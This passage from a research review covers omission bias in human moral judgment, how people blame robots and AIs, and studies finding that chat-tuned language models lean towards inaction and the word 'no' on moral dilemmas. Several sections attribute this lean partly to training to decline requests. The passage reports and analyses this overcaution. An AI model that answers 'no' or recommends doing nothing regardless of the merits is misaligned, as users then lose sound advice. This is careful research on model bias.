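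Making the stakes real halved refusals in the mouse experiment but left them unchanged in the tuberculosis experiment. Distance may explain the difference, since the mice were a few feet away and the patients were in another country. It could also be chance, because the mouse result comes from one fairly small comparison. Some people still refused in both experiments.

Refusals are less common when the stakes are money. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used drawings of a trolley heading for bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. Pulling a lever sent the trolley to a side track with a different number of bags. The 301 participants answered 15 versions, including five bags against one and one against five. Because the same person answered both, this is a paired-frame test.

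In the six versions with unequal numbers of bags on both tracks, about 87% of participants always destroyed the smaller number. Of the other 40, only 14 ever stood aside when pulling the lever would have saved more money, so at least 26 must have sent the trolley towards the larger number at least once. A preference for inaction can't explain that, but carelessness or mischief can. Carelessness fits better, because people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which identifies those who give the first answer that comes to mind, made both kinds of choice less often.

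Dickinson's participants had also answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had always minimized deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to minimize losses in all 12 versions with unequal numbers. When he counted only the versions with money on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Part of the original difference may therefore reflect how carefully people read, since there is little reason to let a trolley destroy money when the other track is empty.

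Real stakes can also make people behave worse. Bostyn and colleagues describe a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and others, in which people were more willing to harm someone for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical one. Both this study and the mouse experiment suggest that people are stricter about harm in hypothetical cases than in real ones. But FeldmanHall's participants harmed someone for money, while the students who shocked one mouse prevented a larger harm, so only the students' behaviour suggests that the gap between act judgments and outcome preferences narrows when the stakes are real.

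People still care about strangers when money is involved. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) reviews experiments in which participants traded money for painful shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. On average, they gave up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one. Brain scans showed that in people who showed this pattern more strongly, an area that responds to profit reacted less to money earned by shocking someone else. Their reactions to the other person's pain didn't explain the difference. This suggests that people value the same sum less when they get it by hurting someone.

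### When the better result needs a bad act

Most trolley experiments record a choice and assume that the participant prefers the outcome with fewer victims. Bénabou and colleagues checked this assumption in another set of games. They first asked each of their 593 participants to choose between sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer and giving €2 to a randomly chosen participant, and 93% chose the charity.

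The researchers then made the donation depend on an objectionable act. To trigger it, participants had to lie to another participant in one game, pay a bribe in another, and make a morally repugnant statement in a third. The statement was anonymous and had no effect on anyone. The participants' own payment never depended on their choice. In the bribery game, 20% gave up the donation, and in the statement game, 44% did.

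These figures give a minimum rate of reversals. At most 7% of participants preferred the €2 option to begin with. Even if all of them were among the 44% who refused to make the statement, at least 37% of participants wanted the donation but turned it down because of what they would have to do. The same calculation gives at least 13% for the bribe. The statement is better evidence because a bribe or a lie also affects someone else, and a participant might dislike that result. Someone could still count having said something vile as part of the outcome, but that is the same move as counting deaths as worse for a parent because she caused them.

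Refusing in one game did little to predict refusing in another. Trolley choices had a correlation of 0.16 with choices in the lying game and no significant correlation with any of the other ten paid tasks. Bénabou and colleagues also counted how often each person put the rule ahead of the result in the six main tasks, which were the trolley, the three games above, a group vote and a test of obedience to a pointless rule. The last column below shows the results expected if everyone had the same one-in-three chance of putting the rule first in each task.

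| Times a person put the rule first | Participants | Expected from a one-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 9% |
| Once | 27% | 26% |
| Two or three times | 50% | 55% |
| Four or more times | 10% | 10% |

The match is close. If the population contained committed rule-followers and committed cost-benefit reasoners, many more people would be in the top and bottom rows. Nearly everyone seems to follow some rules and break others, and people differ in which rules they follow. A developer who learned from trolley questions that a rater was "deontological" would therefore know almost nothing about that rater's view of lying or bribery.

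### Doing nothing to avoid blame

According to *The omission strategy*, people prefer to harm by inaction because others condemn harmful acts more. This strategy works only if other people actually punish harmful acts more than harmful omissions, even when punishing costs them money.

Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, tested this in a game with 580 participants. In each round, one player could press a red button that gained them 40 units of experimental currency and cost a victim 120. Two others could then press green buttons to restore the victim's money for 40 units, split between them if both pressed. If neither did, a bystander could propose fines for the player who pressed red and the two who hadn't pressed green. The fines took effect only if the victim agreed, and the bystander and victim split the cost of imposing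 them.

Pressing red makes the group 80 units poorer, and pressing green makes it 80 units richer, so someone who cared only about the group's total would have no reason to think pressing red was worse than failing to press green. Players still fined harmful acts more than harmful omissions. Handfield and colleagues thought this might be because acts are usually cheaper to police. When one person drops litter on a beach, for instance, everyone nearby fails to pick it up. So they made omissions cheaper to police by running a version in which causing harm took two acts but only one omission. People adjusted a little, but on average still fined acts more.

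Only a sizable minority of players punished harmful acts more than harmful omissions, and players also fined omissions substantially. Many considered it equally fair to punish both, and they tended to fine both. Someone who harms by inaction can therefore expect a lighter penalty on average, but will probably still be blamed.

If omission bias comes mainly from fear of punishment, the bias should fade when nobody can punish. Gärtner and Sandberg (2017) reported three relevant experiments in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* In the first, participants chose either 90 Danish kroner for themselves and 10 for a stranger, or 70 for each. The computer had already ticked one option. Some participants could accept it by letting a 40-second timer run out, while others had to press a button to confirm it. Earlier researchers had often compared doing nothing with choosing against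 a suggested option, which mixes the effect of the suggestion with the effect of having to act. Here both groups got the same suggestion, and only the need to act differed.

Participants were no more likely to take the selfish option when they could do so by doing nothing, and the other two experiments found the same. Gärtner and Sandberg conclude that people often seem more selfish when they can be passive because of other features of inaction, such as suggested options, the effort of acting and not noticing that there is a choice. The result also fits the punishment account, since the recipients were anonymous and couldn't retaliate, but it doesn't test that account because the experimenters never made punishment possible. Keeping extra money is also less serious than causing a death, so people who feel no difference between passive and active selfishness may still feel one between letting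 a child die and killing one.

Fear of blame makes it harder to infer moral judgments from behaviour. Suppose an official believes that opening a dam is right because it would save 20 species and lose only 2, but keeps it shut because she would lose her job over the 2. She approves of the act with the better result but is afraid to carry it out, so her choice can be mistaken for a reversal. Laboratory studies with small, anonymous payments mostly remove that fear, which makes the choices easier to interpret but less like decisions people have to answer for.

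Vaccination involves both the fear of blame and a real risk of death. Handfield and colleagues cite Asch and colleagues' survey of parents, along with a 1996 study by Meszaros and others, for the claim that people typically choose to harm by omission. The survey linked refusal to omission bias but didn't show that refusal is typical. It also can't separate parents who thought vaccinating was wrong from parents who feared being blamed for it. The two groups should behave differently where nearly everyone vaccinates. Parents who fear blame should vaccinate there, because they have more reason to fear being blamed for refusing, while parents who object to causing a death should still refuse.

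## How people judge the same choice made by a machine

Nearly all the agents in these experiments have been people, such as a tennis player, a bystander at a switch or the participants themselves. People who rate an AI assistant's behaviour may apply different standards. If they care less about how a machine brings about a result, their ratings of its acts will be closer to their outcome preferences. A model trained on those ratings would then differ less from one trained on outcome preferences than the studies of human agents suggest. If people are stricter with machines that cause harm, the difference will be larger.

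### A repairman and a repair robot

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues set the switch case in a coal mine. A train without brakes will kill four miners unless somebody switches it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Some participants read that a repairman had to decide, and others that "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" did. Participants said whether switching was morally permissible, then learned what the agent had decided and rated how much blame it deserved. People blamed the robot more than the repairman for letting the four miners die.

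Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the experiment in Japan. They then ran a second experiment in Japan and the United States, in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute that drops coal and one worker onto the track. Participants rated blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible".

| Average blame | Switch, human | Switch, robot | Chute, human | Chute, robot |
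|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills one to save four | 38.3 | 36.3 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Does nothing | 22.0 | 30.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |
| Extra blame for acting | 16.3 | 5.9 | 26.9 | 18.7 |

People blamed the robot and the human about equally for killing the one miner, but they blamed the robot 8 or 9 points more than the human for doing nothing. They still blamed the robot more for acting than for doing nothing, although doing nothing led to three more deaths. So omission bias seems weaker when the agent is a robot.

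The effect is small. In the chute experiment, a randomly chosen reader of the idle robot story would give more blame than a randomly chosen reader of the idle human story about 60% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant among the Americans alone. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues report that they repeated the 2015 experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which also wasn't significant. A sample of 200 split between four versions would often miss an effect this small, so their result is weak evidence against it. The best evidence for the effect is a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants, which found it on average, though Scheutz and Malle ran those studies themselves.

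The averages also leave out the people who refused to judge the robot. In the chute experiment, 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese students gave reasons not to judge it, such as that it was just a robot or that its designers were to blame. Komatsu and colleagues excluded them, which makes sense for a study of how people blame robots. But a company that pays people to rate an AI's behaviour gets a rating from everyone, including those who are rating the company instead of the AI.

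Judgments of permissibility differed less between the robot and the human than judgments of blame did. Among Americans, 55% thought it permissible for the robot to open the chute and 57% thought it permissible for the human. Japanese participants judged it permissible for the robot more often than for the human, by about 10 points in both experiments. When Malle's group repeated the original American study, it still found the difference in blame but found none in permissibility.

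Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine being the repairman and understand why he couldn't bring himself to kill someone, but can't do the same for a robot. This fits the finding that people who had said intervening was permissible, and then learned that the agent had held back, blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human. If this explanation is right, people excuse the robot less but apply the same rule about what it may do. A developer might then get much the same answers for an AI as for a human when asking raters whether an act was acceptable, but more criticism of inaction when asking how badly the AI behaved.

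### Judging machines by results

Hidalgo and colleagues compared how nearly 6,000 Americans judged humans and machines in dozens of other scenarios. In each scenario, some participants read that a human had performed an action, and others read that a machine had performed the same action. The researchers concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. More exactly, according to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, judgments of a machine depend on how harmful the action seems, while judgments of a human depend on harm multiplied by intention.

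To illustrate the multiplication with invented numbers, suppose a driver hits a pedestrian, the harm is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people's condemnation of a machine equals half the harm it does.

| What happened | Intention | Condemnation of a human (harm × intention) | Condemnation of a machine (half of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver swerved to avoid a falling tree | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
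| The driver aimed at the pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Hidalgo and colleagues found that people would excuse a human but not a machine for an accident, and condemn the human more than the machine for a deliberate killing.

This could explain why omission bias shrinks for robots. Part of the bias seems to come from people seeing harmful acts as more intentional than harmful omissions, and that part should shrink if intention matters little in judging a machine. The same rule correctly predicts that people blame a robot more than a repairman for doing nothing. But it also implies that they should blame the robot less for deliberately killing the one miner, and they blamed the two about equally.

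Judging a machine "by its outcomes" is also different from applying one's outcome preferences to it. Someone who looks only at the harm a robot did might condemn it for one miner's death, even if its choice saved four others and they think one death is better than four. The measure of harm in these models is also the harm participants perceived. In accidents where human drivers and driverless cars did the same thing, participants rated the car's action as more harmful. Their opinion of the agent seems to have affected their view of the result, much as Liu and Ditto's readers changed their minds about deterrence after reading that execution was wrong.

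### Whom people trust

An AI's users also decide whether to rely on it. In a 2016 study of human agents, Jim Everett and colleagues found that participants trusted a person who refused to push the man off the footbridge more than one who would push him, both in their ratings and in a game played for money. Other groups have repeated the result. People were less suspicious of someone who approved of the sacrifice if they said the decision had been very difficult, which suggests that people judge character partly by how someone responds to the dilemma.

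Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested whether this carries over to machines that give moral advice. In their first study, 1,008 people in Britain gave their opinions on two dilemmas. In one, the victim's death was a means of saving others, as when people hiding from soldiers smother a crying baby. In the other, it was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one soldier. Support for the sacrifice was 42% in the first kind and 70% in the second. Participants then read advice from either human experts or AI advisors, some of whom recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, while others rejected it because killing is wrong.

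People trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, whatever they recommended. Trust in advisors who recommended a sacrifice was also lower when the victim was a means than when the death was a side effect, by about the same amount for AI and human advisors. This is the most direct evidence here on whether people still make that distinction when a machine is involved, and it suggests they do. But the AI only gave advice and a human did the killing, so people might respond differently to a machine that kills.

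Participants trusted advisors they agreed with. After adjusting for agreement, Myers and Everett still found more trust in advisors who rejected the sacrifice, even in the side-effect dilemmas, where most participants favoured it. So a rater could think a sacrifice right and still prefer an assistant that wouldn't recommend it. If developers ask raters which reply they would rather rely on, the answers may favour rule-following more than the same raters' judgments of the acts do.

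The second study compared sacrifices with a milder conflict, such as whether to spend a week building houses for strangers or looking after a lonely mother. It also asked how surprised people were by the advice. They were more surprised when an AI followed a rule or a special duty than when it recommended the greater good, and the reverse held for human advisors. So people expect machines to favor the greater good, which is consistent with the 2015 mine experiment. But they trusted both AI and human advisors more when the advisors rejected the greater good. For sacrifices, after adjusting for agreement, recommending them reduced trust somewhat less for AI advisors than for human ones. The difference was not significant without the adjustment, or in the first study, so it may well be chance.

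People's judgments also depend on the agent's role. Everett and colleagues found in 2018 that people considered someone who put the general good ahead of friends and family a worse friend but a better political leader. In a later experiment in 22 countries during the pandemic, leaders lost trust if they endorsed harmful measures for the greater good, such as compulsory tracing devices, and gained it if they wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. Raters might want different behaviour from an AI that manages one family's appointments, which is more like a friend, and one that allocates a city's vaccines, which is more like an official.

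### Driverless cars, and language models as judges

A self-driving car might itself have to choose whom to hit. Myers and Everett report that Young and Monroe (2019) tested such a case with a switch-style dilemma. People trusted a decision-maker more when it sacrificed one person to save more people, and this preference was the same for humans and AIs, though people trusted humans more overall. This matches the first advisor study, where recommending a side-effect sacrifice raised trust.

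With cars, the person judging may also be the passenger. Someone could sincerely approve of a car that drives into a wall, killing its passenger, to spare five pedestrians, and still not want to buy it. They prefer one death to five when asked as a bystander, but may prefer the outcome in which they survive when asked as the passenger. A developer who collects outcome preferences therefore has to decide whether raters should imagine themselves inside the car, and can't decide this from ratings of the act.

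Developers could also use a language model in place of human raters. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested whether two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, blame driverless cars as people do. They wrote a new story so that the models could not have seen people's answers to it. On a windy day, a car suddenly changes lanes. A supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. The researchers collected ratings in 2023 from 259 Chinese participants and from more than 200 separate chats with each model.

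| Average blame, from 1 to 10 | Human driver | Driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |

All three blamed the machine more, and GPT-4's gap was about twice as large as the human one. However, the question about the driverless vehicle asked how much to blame the automated system *and its manufacturer*, so the ratings can't separate blaming a company for a faulty product from being harsher on a machine.

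Another of their studies reused four accident stories from Hidalgo's book. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less right than the human driver's, as American participants had. But those participants had also rated the car's action as more intentional, while both models generally rated it as less intentional, often explaining that a car has no intentions. A model can therefore reach the same verdict as people for different reasons, and a developer who checks only the verdicts wouldn't notice. Because the stories were about accidents, the study doesn't show whether a model would blame a machine for a sacrifice, and current models may answer differently.

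### From repair robots to chatbots

The evidence for weaker omission bias comes mostly from stories about robots, so it may not apply to a chat assistant, which has no body. *I Need Your Advice… (2021)* describes a follow-up by Malle and colleagues that showed participants what the agent looked like. People blamed humans, humanoid robots and AIs without bodies more for acting than for doing nothing. Only mechanical-looking robots got more blame for doing nothing. If that result is reliable, people who rate a chatbot may show much the same omission bias as when they judge a person. But Komatsu and colleagues found some evidence against an effect of appearance, since the kind of robot their participants imagined was unrelated to how much they blamed it.

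Another attitude could push ratings of AI systems the opposite way. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. A rater with that objection might give an assistant a high mark for declining to book a vaccination and leaving the choice to the parent, even if the rater would have booked it, and that mark would have nothing to do with omission bias. In the mine, no human can take over the switch, which may be why people blame the robot for doing nothing.

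There is less evidence about harm as a means. Hristova and Grinberg compared a human, a humanoid robot and an automated system in dilemmas with and without harm as a means, but Komatsu and colleagues caution that the sample was small. The chute experiment offers an indirect comparison, because dropping a worker onto the track is more graphic than flipping a switch. The extra blame for acting was higher in the chute experiment than in the switch experiment, by about 11 points for the human and 13 for the robot. People seem to dislike a violent method about as much when a machine uses it as when a human does. But the chute experiment also had different participants, including Americans, and the worker's death is still a side effect rather than a means.

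Even for the repair robot, it isn't clear what people want. They may think a robot should save as many miners as possible, or that a robot at a switch should do something useful instead of standing by. We can't tell which from these stories because, as in the standard dilemmas, saving the larger group always requires an act. If the train were already heading towards the one miner, people who hold the first view would want the robot to leave the switch alone, while people who hold the second might still blame it for doing nothing.

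## Tests of language models on dilemmas with the default reversed

In the mine stories, people judged a robot that could save the larger group only by acting. Researchers have also asked language models to make such decisions, and in some studies they reversed the default. This design works better with models than with people. Someone who has just decided whether to open a dam will recognize the dam in the next question and may try to be consistent, but a researcher can give a model each version in a new chat, where it has no record of the other.

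### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces OMIT, a set of tests that each present the same dilemma in two versions. In one test, you have hit a deer with your car and it is lying on the road in pain. You are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, he is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him.

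A model that favors putting the deer down should answer "yes" and then "no", and one that favors leaving it alive should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and "yes" both times as action bias.

As with the two vaccine clinics, no ranking of the two outcomes explains a double "no" unless the model is indifferent between them, and a forced yes-or-no answer can't show whether it is. The friend's role may also explain the double "no", since a person might think it wrong both to tell a friend to kill an animal and to overrule his decision. Lee and colleagues kept bosses and commanders out of this role in case a model deferred to them, but a model may also give some weight to a friend's decision.

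The deer story separates omission bias from *status quo bias*, a preference for the current state of things. The deer is alive in both versions, so a model with status quo bias would stop the friend. The two biases are harder to separate when the default is a plan, because surgery that is already scheduled may itself count as the status quo. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, puts both under one heading, although it cites the work by Ritov and Baron that separated them.

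### Three human samples and four models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who also ran the rope-ladder experiments on learning from outcomes, compared models directly with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They tested GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 from Anthropic and Llama 3.1 from Meta, asking the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

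The first study gave the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas that set a moral rule against cost-benefit reasoning, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and they did so more than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that this held whether or not the act broke a moral rule, so a constraint against breaking rules can't by itself explain the pattern.

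In the other problems, the models were more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required an act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required an act, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. The models' average is about 75%, roughly 25 points above people's, and their preference for inaction raises or lowers that figure by about 25 points. The effect of that preference could be larger, since the higher figure was already close to 100%.

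These results can't show whether a model avoids acting or avoids the word "yes". In the second study, Cheung and colleagues therefore changed the wording of the question but kept the choice the same. Two extra questions about the deer show how this works.

| The friend | Question | A model that always says "no" | A model that never acts | A model that wants the deer put down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
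| Waits for your word | Will you have him do it? | No | No | Yes |
| Is about to do it | Will you stop him? | No | No | No |
| Waits for your word | Will you leave the deer alive? | No | Yes | No |
| Is about to do it | Will you let him go ahead? | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two questions are the ones in OMIT. A model that favors the word "no" would answer them the same way as a model that prefers inaction, so only the bottom two questions can distinguish these tendencies.

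With a new sample of 474 people, Cheung and colleagues again found a stronger omission bias in models than in people. Unlike the people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could flip their advice. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the team reported that GPT-4o was the exception.

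The third study, with 491 people, took everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One example was a roommate who needs help. The researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the gaps for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The biases therefore don't depend on rare, deadly dilemmas, which matters because users are more likely to ask a chatbot about everyday conflicts.

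### What the chat version of Llama can show

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues investigated where the biases come from. According to Dolan, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first was trained only to predict text. Meta had *fine-tuned* the second into a chatbot by training it further on a smaller set of chosen material. Other researchers had fine-tuned the third, Centaur, on about 10 million answers that people gave in 160 psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and "no" biases, and the other two did not.

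All three versions started from the same training on text, so that training alone doesn't produce the biases. Centaur's results also suggest that not all fine-tuning produces them. Something in the chatbot's additional training seems responsible, at least for Llama.

It is harder to say which part of chat tuning is responsible for the biases. Chatbot developers typically use example replies, human ratings and practice at declining dangerous requests, and the comparison changes all of these at once. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. That is plausible, but the paper's summary reports only "some evidence" that chat tuning induces them.

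The model probably didn't copy the "no" bias from its raters' moral judgments, because people don't show it. The bias could come from training to decline requests. A model rewarded for saying "no" to a request for a bomb recipe may also become more likely to say "no" to a question about a roommate. Omission bias could come from the raters, since people do have it and raters may well mark down an assistant that recommends an act that could harm someone. But declining a request is also a way of doing nothing, so training to decline could produce both biases without any contribution from the raters' views about harm.

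The two unbiased versions are also hard to interpret. A model that has only learned to predict text isn't trained to answer questions, and if its answers were close to random, it would show neither bias because it had no settled judgment. Centaur learned to predict what people choose, and people somewhat prefer inaction, so a perfect imitation should show a small omission bias. Perhaps the bias was too small to detect with so few dilemmas. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model, changing only the question put to raters.

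### Which dilemmas, and which models

Lee and colleagues wanted many more moral dilemmas than the 13 that Cheung and colleagues had. They took 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection called MoralChoice and had a language model rewrite each one as a pair with the default reversed, which produced 657 usable pairs. Another model then answered each pair five times, each time as a persona that followed a different moral theory, such as maximising total well-being or obeying universal rules. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 pairs for which at least one persona favoured the same outcome under both defaults and another favoured the opposite outcome under both.

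This selection makes the bias look larger. On average, eight models answered "no" to both questions in 30% of the selected pairs, compared with 17% in a random sample of all 657 and 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. The percentages below describe dilemmas that Lee and colleagues chose for being contested. They also can't show whether the models are more biased than people, because Lee and colleagues didn't give the dilemmas to people.

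| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 1% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
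| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The "B" figures give a model's size in billions of adjustable numbers. Within each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model less often chose inaction both times. Lee and colleagues don't claim that this holds generally, since the two sizes may also differ in their training.

A model that answered at random would score 25% for inaction, 25% for action and 50% for the same outcome. The second column therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the first is inconsistency, like that of the few people in the brain-damage story who preferred treatment when it was riskier. Gemma 3 12B clearly leans towards inaction. Grok 4.3 is inconsistent in both directions about equally, so its 12% in the first column isn't evidence that it prefers inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias among the eight models in the main test and the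 highest rate of action bias.

Lee and colleagues tested a further group of five models that included Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o chose inaction twice in only 6% of pairs, the lowest rate of all thirteen models. It was also the exception to the "no" bias in the earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper. One model is weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if OMIT partly measures a bias toward the word "no".

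### Telling a model to think first

Lee and colleagues then tried four instructions that might reduce the bias. The results are averages for the eight models in the main test.

| Instruction | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" or "no" straight away | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
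| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Thinking step by step halved the rate of omission bias but more than doubled the rate of action bias. The two rates ended up equal, so on average the lean towards inaction disappeared, but inconsistency fell only from 36% to 28%. GPT-4o mini still leaned towards inaction, and Gemma 3 12B now leaned towards action.

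In one dilemma where the step-by-step instruction worked, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B answered straight away, it would neither report the colleague nor withdraw a report that was about to be filed. When it reasoned first, it still would not file a report but would withdraw the pending one, so the patients kept their medicine in both versions.

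Lee and colleagues think that stating a principle first helps, and that a model which commits to an answer too early goes on to justify it. The second claim fits the table, since both instructions that asked for a tentative answer made things worse. Asking the model to imagine the reversed default was the worst of all, which is surprising because someone worried about omission bias would recommend that check.

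The evidence for the claim about principles is weaker. In 517 cases, a model had answered "no" twice and then got the step-by-step instruction. It became consistent in 270, still answered "no" twice in 174, and switched to "yes" twice in 73. The models used the language of moral principles in 61% of the cases that became consistent, but also in 62% of those that switched to the opposite error. When Llama 3.1 8B had to state a principle first, its rate of double inaction rose from 49% to 90%.

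### What a "yes" or a "no" measures

These tests assume that a model's one-word answer reveals a judgment. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, cast doubt on this by repeating an earlier study of driverless-car dilemmas. That study had asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" and inferred their preferences on nine questions, including whether the car should swerve or continue ahead. Oh and Demberg got almost the same results from a small Llama 2 model. When they kept the same 50,000 scenarios but changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the preferences reversed, because the model now chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer.

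The earlier study hadn't spread the victims' features evenly across the two cases, so a model that tends to pick one label could seem to have values. If Case 1 spares the young in 60% of scenarios, for example, a model that always picks Case 1 will appear to favour the young. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings "cannot be upheld". They also had to discard replies in which the model declined to choose because both cases involved deaths, though they consider declining a good response in principle. In unambiguous cases, models answered accurately however the researchers worded the prompt, so the problem seems specific to dilemmas.

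Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured these effects separately by giving 20 dilemmas, mostly the ones Cheung and colleagues used, to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Varying the amount of reasoning produced 23 configurations, with about 1.35 million trials in total.

The basic calculation uses two questions, such as "Do you approve of pushing the man?" and "Do you oppose pushing the man?" Suppose a model favours pushing 30% of the time when "yes" means pushing and 90% of the time when "no" means pushing.

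1. Its lean towards pushing is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of the word cancels out.
2. The pull of the word is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, where a negative number means a pull towards "no". The model's lean cancels out.

The second number still combines a pull towards the word "no" with a pull towards whichever option comes last, because "Answer yes or no" always puts "no" last. Huang therefore printed the options in both orders. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull was −0.91 when "yes" came first, and his formulas imply about −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, is the pull towards the word "no", and the remaining −0.21 is the pull towards the last option.

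The 18% omission bias for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OMIT may have the same problem. Lee and colleagues' instructions name "yes" before "no", and "no" is the passive answer to both of their questions. If the model was drawn to the word "no" and to the last option there too, some or all of that bias may have nothing to do with inaction. Cheung and colleagues' evidence for omission bias is less exposed to this problem because they varied the wording separately.

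An undecided person could sensibly answer "no" to both of Huang's questions, since they neither approve nor oppose. Huang tested whether indecision explained the models' answers by replacing "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels, and their tendency to answer "no" largely disappeared. An undecided model would presumably have kept giving the negative answer under any label.

Using letters as answers also revealed an effect that ordinary rewording can hide. When "A" and "B" stood for yes and no in every combination, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference for either word but still preferred the affirmative answer by 0.42. It tended to agree both that it approved of an act and that it opposed it. Huang emphasizes this result, but when he reversed the whole question in his supplement, as Cheung and colleagues had, the preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, which he couldn't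 distinguish from zero. The large figure therefore seems to depend on the words "approve" and "oppose".

Newer models aren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects when it reasoned as much as possible, but without reasoning it favored particular words, positions and labels. Huang found at least one effect distinguishable from zero in every configuration.

### Dilemmas that a model finds hard

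Huang also had the models rate each option on numerical scales, which gave him a measure of their lean that involved no yes or no. The wording mattered most where this lean was close to zero. He describes the pattern with the same S-shaped formula that turns reward-model scores into probabilities:

chance of choosing an option = 1 / (1 + e^(−(lean ± shift) / s))

The shift is how far the wording moves the model, and a small s means that the model's choices have little randomness. Suppose the shift is 0.2 and s is 0.1. A model with no lean then chooses the option 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. A model with a lean of 0.8 chooses it more than 99% of the time under both, although the shift is the same.

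A test made of easy dilemmas would therefore miss a model's bias. This probably also explains why Lee and colleagues found more bias in the dilemmas on which their personas disagreed, and why Oh and Demberg's models were steady in unambiguous cases. Some models are steady because they have little bias. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to indifferent on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, yet the wording hardly changed its answers.

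Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a different model classify the answer. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% committed to one option. Classifiers from two model families never assigned the same committed reply to opposite sides, and the results agreed well with the numerical ratings (typical correlation 0.87). This partly answers Oh and Demberg, because it suggests that a model can have a fairly stable moral view that a one-word answer distorts. But Huang used free text to study the effect of wording, not of defaults. Paired-frame tests with free-text answers would show how much omission bias remains when the model doesn't have to print "no".

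*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a study that gave ChatGPT and Claude the same wording and answer options that people had seen. The study included extra checks because the position and labels of the options could influence the models' answers. Changing the format for the models would remove these effects, but the models and people would then no longer be answering the same question.

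### Would a less biased model decide better?

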